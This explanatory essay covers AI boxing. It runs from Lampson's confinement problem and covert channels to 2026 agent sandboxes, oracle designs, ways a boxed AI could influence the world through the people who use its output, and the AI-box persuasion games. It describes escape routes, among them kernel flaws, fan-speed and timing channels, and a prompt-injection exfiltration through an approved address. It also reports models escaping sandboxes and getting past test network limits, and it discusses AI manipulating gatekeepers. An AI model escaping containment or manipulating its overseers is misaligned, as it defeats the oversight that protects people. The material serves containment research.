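# The limits of AI boxing: how a confined AI could still influence the world through people, supply chains and hardware

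## What it means to box an AI

AI boxing means running an artificial intelligence on an isolated system, so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators have approved. Researchers also call this AI containment or AI confinement. The box may consist of software, locked rooms, disconnected cables or rules for staff, and usually combines several of these.

People box an AI when they want to run it but don't know whether its aims are safe. They may want answers from it, and an AI restricted to answering questions is called an oracle AI. Or they may want to find out how it behaves. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2016) is written for this second purpose. In its scenario, a team has built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a person at most mental tasks, and wants to test it before use. Testing the system means running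 it, and running a system that capable may be dangerous even in a test.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat containment as a tool for testing and development and say it is not a long-term solution. In their view, an AI that reliably learned what people value and let people correct it would not need a box, but they don't expect developers to build such an AI at the first attempt.

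### Lampson's confinement problem

The technical problem comes from ordinary computer security. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a program written by someone else, called the service. The customer wants the result but does not want the service to pass the data to the service's owner. The confinement problem is how to run any program, even a malicious one, so that it can send information only to its caller.

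A crude way for the service to leak data is to save it in a file for the owner to collect later. Lampson's best-known example is subtler. The owner has to receive a bill, and the service can encode information in the amount. A strict format for bills limits this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it requires much more. An even subtler leak is possible because a busy program slows down the whole machine, which another program on that machine can detect.

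A channel is any path, intended or not, by which information or effects enter or leave a box. Lampson distinguished storage that others can read, legitimate channels such as the bill a customer receives for using a program, and covert channels, which carry information but were not meant for communication.

Lampson called total isolation, where the confined program calls no other program, "quite impractical", since even reading a disk or getting a turn on the processor involves the operating system. He settled for a weaker rule that any program it calls must be either confined or trusted, and the operating system must be trusted. Lampson thought a trustworthy operating system was possible, but saw no rigorous way to find every channel in "any system of even moderate complexity". For the channels that remain, the customer can specify what goes into them and the operating system can enforce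 it, but this reduces speed. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote the security researcher Lipner, who concluded in 1975 that closing the covert channel brings "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Lampson's alternative, which slows the system less, was to accept some leakage and limit it.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied the confinement problem to AI, in reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked how to keep a runaway growth in machine intelligence from leaking out. It defines AI confinement as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, over legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from whoever is in charge of the confinement. Yampolskiy's later essay, *The AI containment problem*, gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel and the computer's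 cooling fan as an example of a covert one, if the AI can control the fan's speed.

Lampson's ceiling on leakage is less reassuring for an AI than for a billing program. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that the ceiling limits harm only if the program has no preference about which bits get out. An ordinary program has no such preference, but a program that reasons about consequences can use a single bit to leak whatever fact does the most damage, such as whether a certain person has a certain diagnosis. The ceiling still limits harm when the damage is spread over a long record, or when the sender and receiver have no shared understanding of which fact the bit is about. The argument is theoretical, concerns two parties who cooperate across the boundary, and does not contradict Lampson's result.

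### What a container has to do

Most people first think of boxing an AI with an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer and other computers. Babcock and colleagues assume that a laboratory can have one, but they object that it leaves the inside of the laboratory unprotected.

Suppose an AI is under test on coding tasks. It receives a faulty program and writes a repair; a script then runs the repair against a set of hidden checks and records a score. Put together, the demands that Babcock and colleagues make on a container come to these:

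- The AI must not get out or send messages except by approved channels. The repaired program comes back to the testers, and nothing else does.
- The test must stay honest. An AI that can edit the file of scores has made the exercise worthless without going anywhere.
- Monitoring must keep working, including tripwires, which are monitors that shut the AI down when they detect something abnormal. The record of its commands should sit where the AI can neither change it nor, ideally, study it.
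- A reset must really reset. If the AI can leave notes for itself in the machine's built-in software, the second run does not start where the first one did.
- Information that would help it get out should stay away from it. The faulty programs should not include the source code of the sandbox, and the comments in them should not name the staff.
- Researchers must be able to live with it. An engineer who cannot install a routine package inside the container will sooner or later open a connection "just for the afternoon".

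Babcock and colleagues admit that the demand for secrecy conflicts with another part of safety research, teaching an AI what people value. To learn this, the AI needs a great deal of information about people, and much of that information would also help it manipulate them.

How strictly to confine an AI depends on what the operators fear and how much expense and inconvenience they will accept. Heavy containment is meant for a superintelligence, and a method qualifies only if there is strong theoretical reason to think that nothing can get around it. Examples are limiting the AI to a few yes-or-no answers, running it entirely in encrypted form, and housing it in a data centre that is very hard to reach. Light containment uses tools such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, which are convenient enough for researchers who don't believe they are near anything dangerous. It would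 probably not hold a superintelligence, but it might hold a weaker AI until its makers noticed what they had.

Medium containment covers measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude, such as specialised hardware, extra live supervision tested with drills, or stopping the AI from accumulating knowledge of its researchers between runs. Babcock and colleagues expected responsible teams in a race to stop at this level, because heavy measures would make them fall behind. The levels therefore differ in cost as much as in strength, and a competitive laboratory is least likely to choose the safest one.

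### The layers of a real box

In practice a box is a set of enclosures, one inside another. The coding test shows what each of them needs from outside.

The innermost layer is the AI program, which for a language model is a very large file of numbers and the software that runs it. The numbers come from training on text that other people wrote, and the software uses libraries that others maintain.

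The program, or the code it writes, runs inside a sandbox, a restricted software environment without access to the rest of the system or the network. The sandbox is only as secure as the operating system's kernel, the central part that enforces the restrictions. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a guide to securing AI agents, notes that standard containers (the most common kind of sandbox on servers) share the kernel of the machine they run on, so a single kernel flaw is enough to allow an escape. For agents that run code they have written, the guide recommends either an extra layer of software in front of the kernel or a lightweight virtual machine.

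A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Confinement then depends on the layer below, which consists of the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several, and the processor features that support the division. It also depends on the physical computer, whose operators bought the chips, memory, power supply and built-in software from companies they have probably never visited. Babcock and colleagues highlight an added difficulty with AI, which runs on graphics processors whose control software is complicated and needs unusually deep access to the hardware.

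The building that houses a boxed AI has locks and walls, but it also relies on an electricity supply, air conditioning and contractors. Staff choose the AI's coding tasks, read its code repairs, install updates and hold the keys. Anyone who talks to the AI or decides what may leave the box is a gatekeeper, and these people have regular contact with the outside world.

A box's trusted base is all the hardware, software and people that must behave correctly for the box to contain the AI. The trusted base depends in turn on the supply chain, which is the outside firms, people, parts and programs that go into making and running the system. Even a coding test in a locked room with no network depends on thousands of strangers having done their jobs properly.

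The standard answer is defence in depth, which uses several protective layers so that one failure does not defeat the whole. Babcock and colleagues wanted the layers to be of different kinds, because every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had critical flaws within the previous two years. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) takes the nuclear power station as a model, with safe design at the core, then limits and circuit breakers, then isolation, then emergency measures outside. It also calculates how risk builds up with repeated use. If each use of an AI carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90 per cent. That might be tolerable for a machine that answers a thousand important questions and is then retired, but over 10,000 uses the chance falls to about 37 per cent. The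 calculation also assumes that each use is independent, which is doubtful for an AI that can wait for a good moment. Protective layers may not be independent either, since a fault in the processor can compromise both a sandbox and a virtual machine running on it.

### Escape and outside influence

An AI escapes when it, or its control over a system, gets outside the box. For example, it might copy itself to another computer or take over the machine meant to confine it. An AI can escape without being hostile. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that the company has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task.

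Outside influence happens when the AI changes the world in a way it intends while staying inside the box. In the coding test, the repair passes every check and the company puts the code into a product. If the AI wrote the code to make the product behave in a way that the AI favours and the company does not, it has affected every customer. The AI never left the sandbox, and no layer failed, because the code went out through the approved channel and the company was running the AI to produce code for use outside.

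Yampolskiy's definition doesn't count this as a failure, because the operators authorised the exchange. Lampson's confinement problem also excludes it, since the confined program may always talk to its caller. Lampson wrote that a service can injure its customer by leaking or by not performing as advertised, and he knew no general technical solution to the second problem short of certifying the program. He set it aside partly because a cheated customer at least has the bad results as evidence. That evidence helps little when the result is ten thousand lines of code that nobody has read closely, and the argument that every useful box leaks becomes persuasive in such cases.

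The words "in a direction it aims at" are also needed because every program that anyone uses affects the world, even one in a pocket calculator. They exclude effects the AI didn't aim for, such as an honest mistake in the repair. However, operators can see an AI's effects but have to infer its aims.

Data can leave a sandbox that is working as designed. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could get Anthropic's Claude to send a user's documents to a stranger through an internet address that Anthropic had approved because the product could not work without it. "The sandbox worked perfectly," the company writes. This was not outside influence in the strict sense, because the aim was the attacker's, but an AI with its own aim could have used the same path. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving everything that anyone can do there.

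### How companies sandbox AI agents in 2026

The early papers describe a sealed room with one AI of unknown character, a cluster of computers with no internet connection, and a few carefully screened staff. The boxes in daily use in 2026 are for agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. These boxes differ from the sealed room in almost every respect.

The model usually runs on its maker's servers, outside the sandbox. It sends out commands, and the sandbox limits what those commands can do. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, says that the restrictions apply to the commands that Codex starts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the sandboxes in its testing software Inspect as places to execute the code of an agent's tools. This arrangement protects the user's files from a bad command, but it isn't designed to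 confine the model.

Anthropic confines Claude in three ways. Code that Claude writes in the ordinary chat product runs in a temporary container on the company's servers, which lasts for one session. Claude Code, a tool for programmers, works on the user's own machine. Its sandbox lets it read files and write in one working folder, with the network off by default, and it asks permission for anything else. Claude Cowork, for people who can't be expected to judge code, runs commands in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen. At first the program that steers the agent also ran in the virtual machine. Anthropic moved it out because a fault there made the whole product unusable, and judged the loss of security minimal since the commands still ran inside. The change put convenience ahead of security, much as the 2017 guidelines had predicted.

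The gatekeeper has also changed, as both companies now let software approve some actions. Before Claude Code had a sandbox, it relied on asking users to approve its actions. They approved about 93 per cent of requests and paid less attention the more they saw. The sandbox cut the number of requests by 84 per cent. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer that approves low-risk actions, a list of permitted internet destinations and detailed logs. Anthropic's automatic reviewer lets through about 17 per cent of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task, so the company calls it one layer and not a substitute for a sandbox. Codex's network access is off by default, but users can turn it on or choose full access with no sandbox.

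Organisations that test AI models are stricter. AISI grades isolation by which tools the model may use, how well the host machine is protected, and what the model can reach over the network. Other government bodies and Apollo Research, a private testing group, have adopted its software. Even so, the old ideal of keeping an AI ignorant of its surroundings has proved hard to meet. AISI ran an agent called OpenClaw with all outside connections blocked, apart from internal links to the language models it needed, and told it to find out where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out the operator's full name and pieced together a timeline of the team's research. An ordinary, fairly careful sandbox can therefore reveal a lot to an agent told to look, though the test doesn't show whether the agent would have done so unprompted.

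Nearly all of this is light containment on the scale of Babcock and colleagues, which may be the right choice for a tool that edits spreadsheets. Tests of the most capable models may need stronger containment. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's models got past the network restrictions of a test in July 2026, security experts said such restrictions may no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking skills and testers may have to go back to air-gapped systems.

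## Why an AI in a useful box can still affect the world

Suppose the security experts get their air-gapped laboratories, and the walls, software and staff all work perfectly. The AI can then affect the world only through the output its operators take from it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from this assumption and find the problem still there, because people read the AI's answers and act on them. The argument fits in four lines:

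1. A box is worth having only if people use what comes out of it.
2. Using what comes out changes the world.
3. The AI helps to determine what comes out.
4. So the AI has some influence on the world.

The conclusion is weak. It doesn't involve escape, harm or any aim of the AI's, so it doesn't establish outside influence. The best-known versions of the argument have much stronger conclusions.

### The prisoner, the simulated world and Alice

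*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) disputes the engineer Eric Drexler's argument that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, the prisoner could spend ten years on one reply while the masters waited about five minutes.

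In the revised magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), the prisoner comes up with "a way to escape", which could also mean picking a lock. The original wording fits the usefulness argument better because the masters take the advice on its merits and the prisoner goes free as a side effect. Both versions assume that the prisoner wants to leave and give the prisoner time to think, but time to think can't replace facts about the masters.

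In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, to whom Yampolskiy replied, considered running an AI in a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He called a truly leakproof version impossible, "or at least pointless", because an AI that is useful or even interesting must have some effect on people. They must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out. Chalmers added that the operators must also stop information from leaking in. An AI that has read human texts can model human psychology, and could then behave in whatever way would persuade its observers to release it. Even a simulated world without any texts contains traces of its designers' choices.

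Language models fail this second condition before they are boxed, because their makers train them on human writing. Stuart Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, also doubted that restricting the input would help much against a superintelligence. It could infer a great deal from any question, and the people asking could not know how much they had revealed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument bluntly in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an essay on the website of their book about superintelligence. They grant that computers buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe, but nobody could use them to cure cancer. So they imagine an AI that may talk to one person, Alice, who is supposed to turn its ideas into technology that no human could have invented. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can in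 effect act in the world through her.

The two writers say their argument holds even if Alice isn't gullible and breaks no rules, since carrying out the AI's plans is her job. Readers often mistake it for the narrower claim that a clever AI could persuade any gatekeeper to let it out, as Yudkowsky once did in a role-played version of that contest. The writers conclude that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and that people lose that safety when they let it affect the world in order to use it.

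That last step does not hold in every case. Alice does not understand what she is doing because she has asked for something beyond human understanding. If she asks for a better delivery timetable, she can read it and see whether the vans arrive.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise seems to hold even for boxes built for testing, where nobody wants the AI's work for its own sake, because people use the test results to decide whether to release the AI, retrain it or shelve it. An AI that behaves well because it has recognised the test influences that decision. *The Singularity*, Chalmers's later reply to commentators, shows how much may depend on the decision. Yampolskiy had argued that nobody should ever release a boxed AI, even one they had reason to think benign. Chalmers wasn't sure, since someone will probably build an unconfined AI eventually and it would be better if the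 first one were benign.

The same reply describes about the least intrusive use of a box yet proposed. Chalmers imagines superintelligent beings who run millions of simulated universes overnight and collect statistics at the end. He thinks these unobserved simulations might pose little danger to the beings who run them. But the statistics are still an output that someone intends to use.

On the second premise, Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that people consult an oracle so that what they learn can influence their decisions. A single answer may change nothing if it confirms a plan that would have gone ahead anyway, but it would be hard to justify buying an oracle that never changed anyone's mind. Refusing to answer can also have effects. For example, investors who hear that the oracle couldn't assess a company may take it as bad news.

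The third premise is ambiguous. The AI may help to determine the output just by being one of its causes, as a pocket calculator does. But a calculator has no discretion over its output, because 7 × 8 has only one right answer. An AI has more influence than a calculator only if it has discretion, meaning that its users would accept any of several outputs and something in the AI determines which one they get. For example, the faulty program in the coding test might have thousands of acceptable repairs.

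*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a forecast can change the event it concerns, so there can be several different forecasts that would each come true if the oracle announced them. Even a strictly honest AI that made only correct predictions could choose among these. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes an oracle that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text, with less control and less bandwidth than other agents.

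The four-line argument holds, but if "helps to determine" means only "is one of the causes of", everything it proves about an AI is also true of a calculator. The argument is a reason to worry only if the AI has discretion over its answers, and how much it has depends on what people ask it.

### Counting the bits

If an AI can affect the world only through its answers, an obvious precaution is to keep them very short. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined such limits in 2012. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes an oracle that may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Armstrong expected this restriction to make manipulating anyone through conversation much slower.

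A choice among three answers carries at most log₂(3) bits, or about 1.585. A thousand answers carry at most 1,585 bits, or 198 bytes, which is two to three lines of print. Sending a one-megabyte design file (eight million bits) would take about five million answers, or nearly ten years at one question a minute, day and night.

Looser formats let the oracle convey much more information per answer. Armstrong considers letting it state a probability to three significant figures. That allows at least 900 different answers, so each one can carry nearly ten bits, and about 800,000 answers would be enough to convey the megabyte. But the operators would need fewer follow-up questions, so the looser format may not be worse overall.

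An AI could reach these ceilings only by ignoring the questions and using every permitted answer equally often. If the operators would catch a false answer to nine questions out of ten, at most 100 answers in a thousand can carry a hidden message, and the 198 bytes shrink to about 20. The calculation also assumes that only the answer varies. The time the AI takes to reply is another covert channel unless the operators release every answer on a fixed schedule.

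Armstrong and O'Rourke generalise the idea as the low-bandwidth oracle, whose operators estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. But nobody knows this length, and several safe messages can combine into a dangerous one. In their example, the operators trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for half the answer each. If they can't verify the first half until they have the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message instead. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the operators to verify and reward each answer before asking for the next, and to base each reward on that answer alone, so that the AI has no reason to plan across a series.

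### What a single answer can decide

A limit on bits keeps hidden messages short, but it doesn't limit what people do with a permitted answer. Suppose a company asks a boxed AI whether the ground at a site will support a battery factory. If the AI answers "yes", the company spends a billion dollars and several thousand people move to the town, and if it answers "no", the site stays a field. Either answer carries less than two bits, and the size of its consequences depends on what the company had already decided to do in each case.

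The AI also needs fewer answers when people have already done most of the design work. Spelling out the megabyte design takes five million three-way answers, but if engineers already have a catalogue of 1.5 million candidate designs, the AI can single one out with 13, since 3¹³ is 1,594,323.

Schroeder de Witt's point about well-chosen bits applies to decisions as well as leaks. An AI might answer 999 questions honestly and give a misleading answer to the one about the factory. Armstrong accepted that an oracle limited to short answers could still push human development in a certain direction through the content of those answers.

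Armstrong and O'Rourke think a low-bandwidth oracle is least suited to questions where naming a possibility makes it likely. If the oracle picks the share that will rise most this week and investors hear of it, their buying may make the answer correct. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. For questions with no obvious right answer afterwards, they suggest comparing the oracle's choice with a random one. A foundation that asks which research project to fund could also fund one chosen at random, and reward the oracle for how much better its own choice did. This makes the oracle easier to judge, but the foundation pays for two projects.

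### Narrow questions, checked answers and reversible uses

People can reduce the AI's discretion by asking narrower questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) proposes oracles for a single domain, such as mathematical computation. This challenges the stronger version of the third premise, because a well-posed calculation leaves the AI little to choose. An AI that does only algebra also doesn't need to learn about people, which partly meets Chalmers's second condition. But the paper warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in a narrow oracle to manipulate its user.

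An AI restricted to one domain can't be used to answer questions outside it. Vinge made a related objection to building rules into a superhuman machine. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

Checking answers also undermines the third premise, because the operators can discard outputs that fail. The clearest case is a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, since it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. For other questions, Armstrong suggests a random audit. The operators ask only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then exhaustively test a random sample of, say, a thousand answers. They must draw the sample after the AI has answered, or it might behave differently on the questions it expected them to test.

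If the operators check a thousand of the AI's answers and all are right, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of its answers are wrong, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But 100,000 answers could still include about 300 wrong ones, and an AI with an aim of its own would not scatter them at random. The operators could check every high-stakes answer, but they would then be doing the work they hoped to hand over. They would also have to give up questions that people can't answer at all, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard answering those as the whole motivation for building a superintelligence.

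Another possibility is to act on the AI's output only in ways that people can undo. The idea is that using the output would still change the world, but the change would not have to last. A firm can try the AI's delivery timetable for a month and keep the old one in case it needs it. People cannot try out a factory or a surgical operation in this way, and the firm will restore the old timetable only if somebody notices a reason to. A long series of decisions, each reversible at the time, could also leave a society unable to give up the AI. Armstrong warned that an oracle might become so important to the economy that nobody would dare turn it off, whatever it did.

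### Oracles with no stake in the outcome

Some researchers accept all four lines of the argument and try to build an AI whose goals don't depend on what happens after it answers. Its answers would still change the world, but it wouldn't choose them to bring about a particular outcome.

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their version, the counterfactual oracle, for the worst case. They assume that the AI has unlimited intelligence and values escape above everything else, and that at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it. Their design separates the answers that people read from the answers that earn a reward. A random process occasionally triggers an "erasure", which means that nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system then waits for the event, compares it with the prediction and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down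 with no reward, and only then read its answer.

The oracle's reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity being predicted, o is the oracle's prediction, and I is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which gives the highest expected score when the forecaster reports its honest expectation. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what F would be if nobody read the answer. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it gets no reward when its answer is read.

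Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people heard a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. Only a public prediction of 10.5 would have come true, because 70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for erased predictions but not for published ones.

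The design thus gives a correct answer about a world in which nobody asked the question. Heitzig objects that this is the wrong world to describe to someone who has read the answer. It may still be the right one for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can make false by acting on them. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures occur only in the world model the AI uses for planning.

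The other drawbacks are practical. An automatic system must be able to score the answer, so asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. After an erasure, the operators also must not ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could predict this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

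If the oracle predicts the world in which people do read its answer, it again has to choose between answers. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, knowing that her investors will see the reply. Any of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would become correct if the oracle announced it. Rewarding accuracy doesn't settle which to announce. With squared error, the expected penalty for a self-fulfilling probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for 0.8 but 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9. The oracle would be choosing whether the company probably fails or probably succeeds, with no instructions on how to choose.

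It could score even better by being dishonest. On the response curve that Heitzig uses, announcing that the company is certain to succeed gives it a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, and the predictor an expected penalty of only 0.05. This false announcement scores better than any of the three that would come true. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) studies this gap between the best-scoring prediction and the one that matches the forecaster's beliefs once it is public. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes to remove the incentive by making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. A predictor that steers events towards an easily predicted outcome then makes the task easier for its rivals too, so it gains no advantage.

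Heitzig prefers to take the choice away from the oracle. The oracle uses a fixed rule to compute a set of probabilities from what would happen if it gave no answer, and reports that set. The rule selects the smallest set that remains correct whichever part of it the readers act on. In the worked example, the company's chance is 0.4 if the oracle gives no answer, and the reported set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because expectations that start at 0.4 fall towards 0.1. A more even-handed rule includes every self-fulfilling value, but the range it reports, from 0.10 to 0.90, gives the founder very little information. The designers also have to choose between the two rules, so they take on some of the discretion that the machine had.

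All these schemes depend on the AI aiming at what its designers reward, which is far from certain. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a capable AI trained on rewards may come to aim at controlling the mechanism that delivers them. Such an AI would have reason to care about what happens outside the box, whatever reward formula its designers wrote.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to avoid this by changing how the AI learns. Earlier work tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence, whereas this plan would train the AI inside the box in a way that makes it unlikely to develop preferences. The predictor learns from a fixed collection of statements to estimate how probable other statements are. Most of its sources go in as records that someone claimed something, so that it treats human goals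 as facts to explain and doesn't adopt them. Most importantly, the consequences of its predictions never feed back into its training. A separate layer uses the predictor to estimate how likely each answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk exceeds a threshold.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Only a tiny fraction of possible predictors do this, and nothing in the training favours them. The proof assumes that dangerous predictors are that rare and that the training behaves as described. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who misuse correct answers. The step that sorts claims from facts so far has a list of requirements but no algorithm.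 The approach also excludes training the predictor on rewards for achieving results in the world. Developers who want an agent have to build it around the predictor and do without any answers the safety layer withholds.

### From some influence to serious harm

The four lines establish that a boxed AI has some influence. To conclude that it could do serious harm on purpose, one has to add more:

5. The AI aims at some outcome that its users would reject.
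6. Some of the outputs that they would accept serve this aim.
7. The AI can tell which ones.
8. Nobody notices and stops the harm in time.

Vinge assumes without argument that the AI has a bad aim. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume it deliberately, because a design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in easier ones. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons to expect such an aim. Training on human writing may teach an AI human drives such as self-preservation, rewarding it for pleasing people adds pressure to steer them, and researchers have documented deceptive behaviour in existing models. These reasons make the fifth premise reasonable to plan for, but they don't establish that any particular boxed AI has a lasting aim outside its task.

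The sixth premise depends on the question the AI is asked. One way to measure how much the AI can affect the outcome is to compare what would happen after each answer its users would accept. A sum has only one right answer, so there is nothing to compare. In Heitzig's example of the founder, the company's chance of success differs by 80 percentage points depending on whether the AI gives the lowest or the highest honest answer. If users ask the AI to invent a new technology, nobody can list the acceptable answers or their effects.

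An AI needs foresight as well as intelligence to know which output serves an aim. The AI in the factory example can easily foresee that "yes" leads to a factory. It would find it much harder to foresee how the new town will vote in ten years, and Vinge's extra thinking time wouldn't supply the missing facts. Armstrong recommends resetting the AI after each run, which can make planning harder still. The most worrying cases are therefore those in which one answer directly settles something large.

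Alice matters most to whether anyone would notice a problem in time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to checking a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to trick the inspector. If that comparison holds, it is hard to reject their conclusion that people give up their safety by making the AI useful. The conclusion is much less convincing for a weaker AI whose work Alice can follow. In that case, the risk grows gradually as she asks for more and takes more on trust. Commercial pressure encourages both. *From AGI to ASI* observes that, despite proposals for AI that doesn't act, developers have strong economic and practical reasons to reduce human oversight.

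## People inside and outside the project

Alice stands for everyone who turns an AI's output into something real, and a working project has many such people, each of them a channel for information. Information leaves the box when an engineer reads the AI's answer, and it has effects when she repeats it, acts on it or changes the box because of it. Operators can limit the capacity of a cable and wipe a disk between tests, but an engineer remembers what she read, can talk about it with others and may later work for a competitor. People also carry information into the box through the questions they ask and the traces they leave on the machines.

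### Gatekeepers, other staff and outsiders

Most of the argument about people has concerned gatekeepers. A gatekeeper with the right permissions can cause an escape with one decision.

Other staff, such as system administrators, technicians, guards, cleaners and the managers who set the budget, may never talk to the AI. Some of them have more power over the box than any gatekeeper, because they hold the keys or install the updates. This group also includes visiting contractors, whom attackers have used to get into isolated industrial plants. An AI can reach these people only indirectly, for example through a colleague who talks to it or a fault report that it helped to write.

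Outsiders act on what the AI produces. They may be customers who install its code, officials who read its forecasts, or employees of suppliers who make a part to its specification. Most of them couldn't release the AI, so they matter mainly because it could influence the outside world through them. They have had no training and may not know that an AI is involved. For example, if the AI drafts an order for replacement parts and an engineer sends it under her own name, the supplier's technician sees a message from a customer.

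The technician probably couldn't tell the difference by reading closely, either. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, judges in live text chats mistook GPT-4.5, now an old model, for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona, and much less often when it wasn't. Those judges were trying to spot the machine, while a technician with forty orders to fill is not.

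### The AI-box experiment

The best-known evidence about gatekeepers comes from a game. When people proposed isolating a dangerous AI on a computer, Yudkowsky would reply that it could persuade someone to let it out. One of them found it hard to imagine any words that could make him break a firm resolution. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky recalls offering to play the AI and to pay him $10 if the AI was still in the box at the end.

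*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) summarizes the rules. Two people exchange text messages for two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking throughout. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily agrees to release the AI, so a slip or a trick doesn't count. The AI player may lie but may not offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper may be as irrational as they like, and can win by refusing everything until the time is up.

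Yudkowsky won the first game in March 2002. He won another that July, for $20, against someone who couldn't imagine even a superhuman AI persuading him. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing list message, that this game took about four hours. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could get them to release him. After checking that they could afford to lose the money, he played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

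Yudkowsky has won three of his five games, and the transcripts are secret. When a reader asked to see them, he replied that everyone would look at the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. Not knowing what had happened would make it harder for them to convince themselves they were safe. Another reader doubted that such games would prove anything, since the AI player might lie, even when agreeing to the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper decides whether anyone broke the rules and must personally announce the release. This guards against a dishonest AI player, but not against a gatekeeper who misreports the game or two players who agree to lie about it.

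Others have repeated the game, with mixed results. A player who goes by Tuxedage won one of four games as the AI in 2013, against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. A third person read the log and confirmed that both had kept to the rules. Tuxedage reported the win in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*; the other win in the title was as gatekeeper. Tuxedage also wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and that victories for the AI were the exception.

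Tuxedage then lost two games as the AI player, and described them in detail in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*. Both gatekeepers had bid for the chance to play, which cost $300, or $750 in total if they lost. Before the games, they put the AI player's chances of winning at 2 per cent and under 1 per cent, while Tuxedage put them at 90 and 85 per cent. Both gatekeepers said afterwards that they had come close to giving in, and guessed that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

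In 2024, Datawitch played gatekeeper against a housemate, with no money at stake, and lost after about four hours. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, a player called Double describes a game with a witness in which the AI player ran out of ideas and gave up.

### What the games can and cannot show

The games do show that people can be wrong when they are sure no text could make them give in. Several such people gave in within an evening. One opponent who beat Tuxedage also concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how likely one is to be persuaded.

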